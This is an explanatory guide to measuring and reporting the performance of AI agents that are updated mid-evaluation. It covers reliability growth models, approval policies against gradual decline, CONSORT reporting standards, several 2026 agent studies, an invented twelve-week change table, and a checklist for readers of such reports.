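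### Models of gradual improvement

Engineers who test new machines face the same difficulty, because they repair each fault as they find it and the machine at the end isn't the one they started with. They often use a *reliability growth model*, which fits a trend to the whole record. The Crow-AMSAA model, named after the statistician Larry Crow and a US Army agency, assumes that the expected number of failures after n sessions is

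N(n) = λ × n^β

where λ sets the scale. If β is below 1, failures are becoming rarer. The slope of this curve gives the current failure rate, which is β times the average rate so far.

If an agent has failed 30 times in 1,000 sessions and β is 0.7, its average failure rate is 3 percent, but its current rate is 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 percent. The model predicts about 19 failures in the next 1,000 sessions if the team keeps improving the agent at the same pace.

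The team estimates β from the sessions in which the failures happened. If failure i happened at session nᵢ and the run has T sessions, the estimate is the number of failures divided by the sum of ln(T/nᵢ). Early failures make the sum larger and β smaller. With only 30 failures, the 95 percent interval is about 0.47 to 0.97 for β and about 1.3 to 3.5 percent for the current failure rate. The agent has probably improved, but its current failure rate could still be 3 percent.

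This model suits an agent that gets many small repairs. It can be badly wrong after a single large change, as the three-version example shows. Versions A, B and C failed 192, 60 and 40 times. If the failures were spread evenly within each version, β is 0.94, which suggests slight improvement, and the model estimates the current failure rate at 27.5 percent. But version C failed in 40 percent of its 100 sessions. Those sessions have little influence on the estimate because most of the record comes from A.

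Other growth models exist, but there is little evidence for preferring one. The software-engineering blog Shape of Code counts 18 in a 1987 textbook and argues that too little failure data is available to show that any proposed model consistently predicts better than the others. A team should therefore use a growth curve to decide whether its repairs are helping, and use sessions from the latest version to report how good the agent is.

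### How far an old record supports a replacement

Safety engineers often have to approve software whose predecessor has a long, clean record. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) combines that record with the assessor's confidence that the new system is better. Its Bayesian method starts with stated degrees of belief and updates them with evidence. The method is conservative, to avoid overstating the new system's reliability.

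Confidence in a new version of an agent depends on both the evidence about the old version and the evidence that the new one is no worse. Suppose the old version has had 250 sessions without a serious error, so the team is 95 percent confident that its error rate is below 1.2 percent. The team is also 90 percent confident that the new version is no worse. The chance that at least one of these claims is wrong is at most 5 plus 10, or 15 percent, so the team can be at least 85 percent confident that the new version's error rate is below 1.2 percent.

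More data on the old version can't raise this figure above 90 percent. Even after a million clean sessions with the old version, the team would still have a 10 percent doubt about whether the replacement is as good, and only evidence about the replacement can reduce that doubt.

The old record makes the new version's sessions more informative. If the remaining 15 percent is the chance that the new version makes serious errors in 5 percent of sessions, then 40 sessions without one raise the team's confidence from 85 to about 96 percent. With no other evidence, 40 clean sessions would leave error rates of up to 7.2 percent plausible. But if the error rate the team fears is only 2 percent, the same 40 sessions raise its confidence to just 89 percent, because a version with that error rate would often complete 40 sessions without a serious error.

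The result depends on the evidence for the 90 percent figure. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) develop this kind of reasoning in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* for labels such as "proven-in-use", which certifiers apply to critical systems. An engineer who has fixed one fault in a simple program may have good reason to think the rest still works, but a team that switches to a vendor's newer model has less reason for confidence. The newer release of Claude 3.5, for example, did worse than the old one on emergency medicine. A team can also check the figure against its own history. The support company's two updates produced one better version and one worse, which hardly justifies 90 percent confidence in the next.

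The team can also roll out the new version in stages. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) propose using a new system's safe operation so far to justify extending its use, while keeping the risk acceptable. After n clean sessions, the upper limit on the rate of serious errors is roughly 3/n, so another n sessions should produce about three at most. For example, after 50 clean sessions the company could allow 50 more, then 100, then 200. Going straight from 50 sessions to 500 more could lead to about 29 serious errors.

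### The slow decline when each update is compared with the last

Lonkar's fixed reference guards against a slow decline that medical statisticians call *bio-creep*. Bio-creep happens when each new drug has to be only "not much worse" than the last one approved.

*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulates a series of updates to a program that classifies patients as ill or healthy. An update was acceptable if it improved either sensitivity (the share of ill patients detected) or specificity (the share of healthy patients cleared) and lowered the other by no more than 5 percentage points. Each proposed update lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, and the two measures took turns falling. Each update was therefore acceptable on its own, but every two in a row lowered both measures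 by 1.25 points.

The table gives average results for this simulation and for a second one, in which the proposed updates first improved and then alternately declined and recovered. The two measures were almost equal throughout, so the table shows only sensitivity.

| An update has to be acceptable compared with | Final sensitivity, steady decline | Final sensitivity, ups and downs |
|---|---|---|
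| The latest approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| The first version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Every approved version so far | 77.8% | 79.9% |
| No updates allowed | 78.8% | 69.7% |

The program lost about 7 points during the steady decline when each update was compared only with the latest version. Comparing updates with the first version prevented that loss but failed in the second simulation, because the program had already improved and an update could lose most of the gain and still be better than the original. Requiring each update to be acceptable against every approved version worked well in both simulations. This policy also limits the total chance of error across a series of tests.

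The stricter policy delays good updates. In a simulation where the program kept learning from new patients, its final performance under this policy was almost as good as under the policy of comparing with the latest version, but its average performance over the simulation was about 2 points lower.

An agent team can get most of the benefit by keeping a fixed reference version, as in Lonkar's procedure, and replacing it only with a version that has proved better, not just similar. Feng and colleagues use a rule like this for what they call benchmarks. The rule complements Lonkar's method of adding up the tolerances, because a reference that can only improve preserves the gains from earlier updates.

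The reference is useful only while the team can run it. If the vendor retires the reference's model, the team can use stored results from the sentinel tasks, or compare each version's lead over a randomised group of human staff. Updating the agent doesn't change the staff, although their performance may improve or decline over time.

Changing conditions are harder to handle. Feng and colleagues also simulated updates that were worse than the current program on average but better at certain times. Even the strict policy approved some of them, and the program did worse than if nobody had updated it. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) confirms that such testing procedures guarantee their error rates only if the data distribution stays the same. Feng and colleagues suggest letting an automatic policy handle routine updates over long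 periods, with experts doing a full review every couple of years. Agents change much faster than medical software, so a support company would need such a review far more often, perhaps after every twelve-week run.

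## Reporting the run, and checking someone else's report

An outsider can judge a run only from what the team writes about it. If the report leaves out a prompt rewrite in week five, readers will assume that the result describes a single version. Clinical researchers have had a reporting standard since 1996, when they first published CONSORT, a list of what every report of a randomised trial should contain.

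### What the standards require

*CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) is the current edition and has 30 items. Item 10 covers "important changes to the trial after it commenced", including any unplanned outcomes or analyses, with the reason for each. Other items cover the treatment participants actually received, interim analyses and stopping rules, and why the trial ended. Authors also have to distinguish planned analyses from those they thought of later.

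The companion guide, *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, adds that authors should say when each change was made, because a change made after someone has seen results by group carries a different risk of bias. It reprints two good examples, in which readers can see that the difference between the groups didn't prompt the change. In a heart trial, a monitoring board that didn't know which treatment patients had received noticed that fewer were dying than expected, and the steering committee then added hospital admissions to the main outcome. In a pair of eczema trials, researchers raised each trial's target from 200 to 303 participants because outside evidence suggested that a smaller change in symptoms was worth detecting.

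Many reports omit this information. The guide cites comparisons of 150 published trials with their protocols. In one set, 62 percent of 102 trials had changed, added or dropped at least one main outcome. In the other, the main outcome differed in 40 percent of 48 trials. None of the 150 reports mentioned the changes, so readers have to find the protocol and compare it with the report to learn what changed.

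Reports in journals that endorse the CONSORT reporting standard tend to be more complete, although Hopewell and colleagues note that nobody can prove the standard is the cause. They also warn against using it to grade the quality of a trial, since researchers can fully report a badly run trial.

Three extensions deal with changes in more detail. CONSORT-AI (2020), for trials of medical AI, requires reports to state the algorithm's version. Its guidance adds that they should say whether, how and why the version changed during the trial. The extension for adaptive designs (2020) separates planned adaptations, the kind that ICH E20 covers, from all other changes. Under it, reports give the decision rules, the decisions made and the interim results behind them. CONSERVE (2021) is for trials that had to change because of outside events such as the pandemic. It calls for a timeline of the changes,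 the names of those who planned and approved them, and a statement of whether interim data influenced them.

An agent team that followed all four standards would report every update it knew about, but could still leave out which version its headline figure describes. None of the four requires a separate result for each version, or the number of sessions on each. Some researchers wanted CONSORT 2025 to require estimands, but the group that wrote it didn't reach a consensus. In CONSORT-AI, a version is a release of one algorithm, which is only part of an agent's configuration. The standards are also written for changes that are few enough to describe one by one, and an agent that edits itself makes too many for that.

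### Three agent studies that changed course

Three agent studies from 2026 give examples of good and weak disclosure. All three tested agents on set tasks rather than with real users, but their methods changed during the study.

Servera Bondroit and Cabezas Martin (2026), in *Everything but the Software*, tested whether coding agents do better if they regularly stop to tidy their code. They ran each of three models 21 times under each of five ways of working, 315 runs in total. In each run, the agent built a small program in ten steps and then had to handle a change request it hadn't seen before. In little more than a week, the researchers replaced the software that controlled the runs fifteen times, mostly to deal with dropped connections and failed requests, so their data come from sixteen versions of that software.

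They separate what they registered before collecting data from what they didn't. The registration covered the five ways of working, the main outcome and a choice of 12, 21 or 33 runs for each combination. It didn't cover their choice of 21, the scheduling or the rules for recovering interrupted runs, which are in the public code history. They label several statistical tests as afterthoughts.

These labels affect how to read one of the most striking results. With Gemini 4 Argon, agents handled the change request in 16 of 21 runs after pausing to review their code without editing it, and in 8 of 21 after pausing to tidy it. The interval for the advantage of reviewing is 8 to 60 percentage points using a method the researchers chose afterwards. Using the more cautious method they had registered, it is −15 to 77, which includes zero.

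The record of the sixteen versions is the weak point. The table listing them gives the number of steps completed on each, from 5 to 1,388, but no results. Servera Bondroit and Cabezas Martin also acknowledge that they have no complete record of which outcomes they had seen when they made each change. The missing records probably did little harm to their main finding, because it fell short of what they wanted. Tidying raised scores by only 1.19 points compared with longer working sessions, and they had hoped for 10. Missing records would be more worrying in a study that reported a success.

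Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, 2026) departed further from their plan but fixed the resulting problems. Their agents had to collect trade records from a data service with deliberate faults. In a plan frozen on June 17, they predicted that agents would do worse if the faults escalated as the agents progressed than if the faults stayed at the same average level throughout. Under the plan, the agent would do all the work itself, and the benchmark's own program would score it.

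In the run Zhang and colleagues first carried out, the scaffold handled most of the task, and the score was the share of records the agent fetched. That score did not account for duplicates and stray rows of totals, which were part of the harm they had predicted. They disclosed the departure from their plan, as Starace did in the GAIA study, and then ran the planned version too. The figures below show how much worse each model did under escalating faults, on a scale from 0 to 1.

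| Analysis | Llama 3.3 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run that departed from the plan | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Planned run, planned scoring | 0.005 (p = 0.39) | 0.016 (p = 0.17) | 0.011 (p = 0.03) |
| Planned run, scored against the correct records | No clear difference | About zero | About zero |

Under the plan, a clear effect in one advanced reasoning model was enough to confirm the prediction, so GPT-5's result formally confirmed it. But GPT-5 had submitted equally correct data under both kinds of stress. The difference in its scores came entirely from other things the benchmark's program scores, such as a tidy log. The same program gave an invented set of records 0.987, the same score it gave the correct set. A reader who saw only one of the three analyses could have drawn the wrong conclusion.

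The paper's limitations section and a table in its supplement mistakenly call the null result from the first run "pre-registered", although the text explains that this run broke the plan. Readers should therefore check labels in tables against the account of what happened.

Zhang and colleagues could carry out the planned version later because their tasks are reproducible. A team with real users can't repeat its September run. It can still apply the planned scoring to its saved sessions if only the scoring departed from the plan, but it can't correct for having run a different agent from the one in the protocol.

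*Measure Before You Manage* (2026), a study of how coding agents manage their working memory, has the clearest labels of the three. It lists an original plan dated August 14 and four amendments dated August 27 and 28. One amendment followed evidence from test runs, one followed a failed calibration run, and one followed a failed test run. The paper marks the last two as not preregistered.

Readers can use this list to trace an amendment to the data it affected. For example, the amendment made after the failed calibration run set out what to do when a method had no way left to shrink the agent's memory. This later happened in 3 of the 24 sets of runs, so the amendment affected part of the final data.

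The paper also separates the tasks used for tuning from new ones. On the tuning tasks, one memory method made 1.6 fewer repeated tool calls per task than dropping the oldest material first. On eight new tasks it made 0.5 fewer per task, and the two methods differed on only two of them.

Its record of the model is weaker, because the agents used an alias with no fixed revision behind it.

### A change table for a twelve-week run

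A team can fill most of these gaps with one table. In the invented run below, an AI support agent and a group of human staff each handle 100 randomly assigned sessions a week from September 7 to November 29, 2026. Each row covers the time until the next change.

| Date | What changed | Who decided | Had they seen results? | Agent sessions | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 7 | The window opens with version A | Set in the protocol | No | A: 400 | A 80%, staff 78% |
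| October 5 | A random half of the agent's customers get a new prompt (version B) after a week with 29 failures | An engineer proposed it and an outside approver agreed | Engineer yes, approver no | A: 200, B: 200 | A 81%, B 82%, staff 79% |
| November 2 | All the agent's customers get version B | An analyst, under a rule in the protocol to adopt B unless it did worse than A | Yes, for A and B | B: 200 | B 83%, staff 80% |
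| November 16 | The vendor alters the model without notice (version C), and sentinel tasks date the change | The vendor | No | C: 200 | C 73%, staff 79% |

The October row shows why the old version's results belong in the table. The failure rate fell from 29 percent in the week before the rewrite to 18 percent with version B, but it also fell to 19 percent with version A, so most of the drop was probably regression to the mean.

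Over all 1,200 sessions, the agent's success rate is 1 percentage point higher than the staff's (95 percent interval −2 to 4). Version A's is 2 points higher (−2 to 6) and version B's is 3 points higher (−2 to 8), but version C's is 6 points lower (−14 to 2). New customers will get version C, so the headline should be that it has succeeded in 73 percent of 200 sessions since November 16, compared with 79 percent for staff over the same dates. The overall figure can follow.

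Halts and grader changes need their own rows, because either can change the success rate. Harmless changes, such as a corrected typo in the chat window, can go in an appendix, along with each version's fingerprint. If the agent edits itself, a table with a row for every edit would be unreadable, so the team should describe the editing procedure and report how many edits the agent made and how much results varied between separate copies of it.

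CONSORT also includes a diagram that shows how many participants the researchers assigned, treated and analysed in each group. An equivalent diagram for an agent evaluation would show how many of each version's sessions were assigned, started, finished, graded and included in the result. A reader could then see whether sessions disappeared between stages, and whether one version lost more than another.

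### Questions for a reader

The questions below apply to any report of a live evaluation. A sign of trouble is a reason to ask the team for more information, and it may have an innocent explanation.

| Question | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|
| Which version does the headline figure describe? | The figure has no version attached, or describes one that users no longer get |
| Did the team publish a dated protocol before the first counted session, and did it follow it? | The main outcome in the report is a minor one in the protocol, or isn't there |
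| When and why did each change happen? | A change dated just after a bad week, with no users left on the old version |
| Had whoever approved each change seen results by group? | The report gives only "the team" as the decision-maker, or doesn't address the question |
| How many sessions did each version have, and how did each do? | Only an overall average, or only the best version |
| Does the report account for every session that started? | The totals don't add up, or the first bad fortnight has become a run-in |
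| Did the comparison group cover the same dates? | The report compares the weeks before an update with the weeks after it |
| How does the team know that the vendor didn't change the model? | An undated model name, with no sentinel tasks and no record of the name returned |
| Did the graders stay the same? | Scores jump when a new reviewer or judge model starts |
| How often did the team look at the results, and why did the run end? | The run ended the first time the agent was ahead, with no stopping rule |

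A reader can answer some of these questions with arithmetic. In the invented run, the agent succeeded in 958 of 1,200 sessions, or 79.8 percent. If the report claimed 81.2 percent, a reader with the change table could work out that the team had left out version C, because the agent succeeded in 812 of the 1,000 sessions run on the other versions.

It also matters who ran the evaluation and who paid for it. The *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* cites a review of 75 methodological studies, which found that industry-funded research reached favourable conclusions about a third more often than other research. When the maker of an agent evaluates it, a buyer should ask for the session records, or for confirmation from an outsider that the table matches them.

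Adding up the answers into a score would be a mistake, because some problems are much easier to fix than others. A team that published only an average can usually calculate the result for each version from its records within a day. But a team that didn't keep a control group, or didn't record who had seen the results before each change, may have no way to recover that information. The result then only describes what happened during those weeks, and the buyer needs a new run before relying on any claim that the agent outperforms the alternative.
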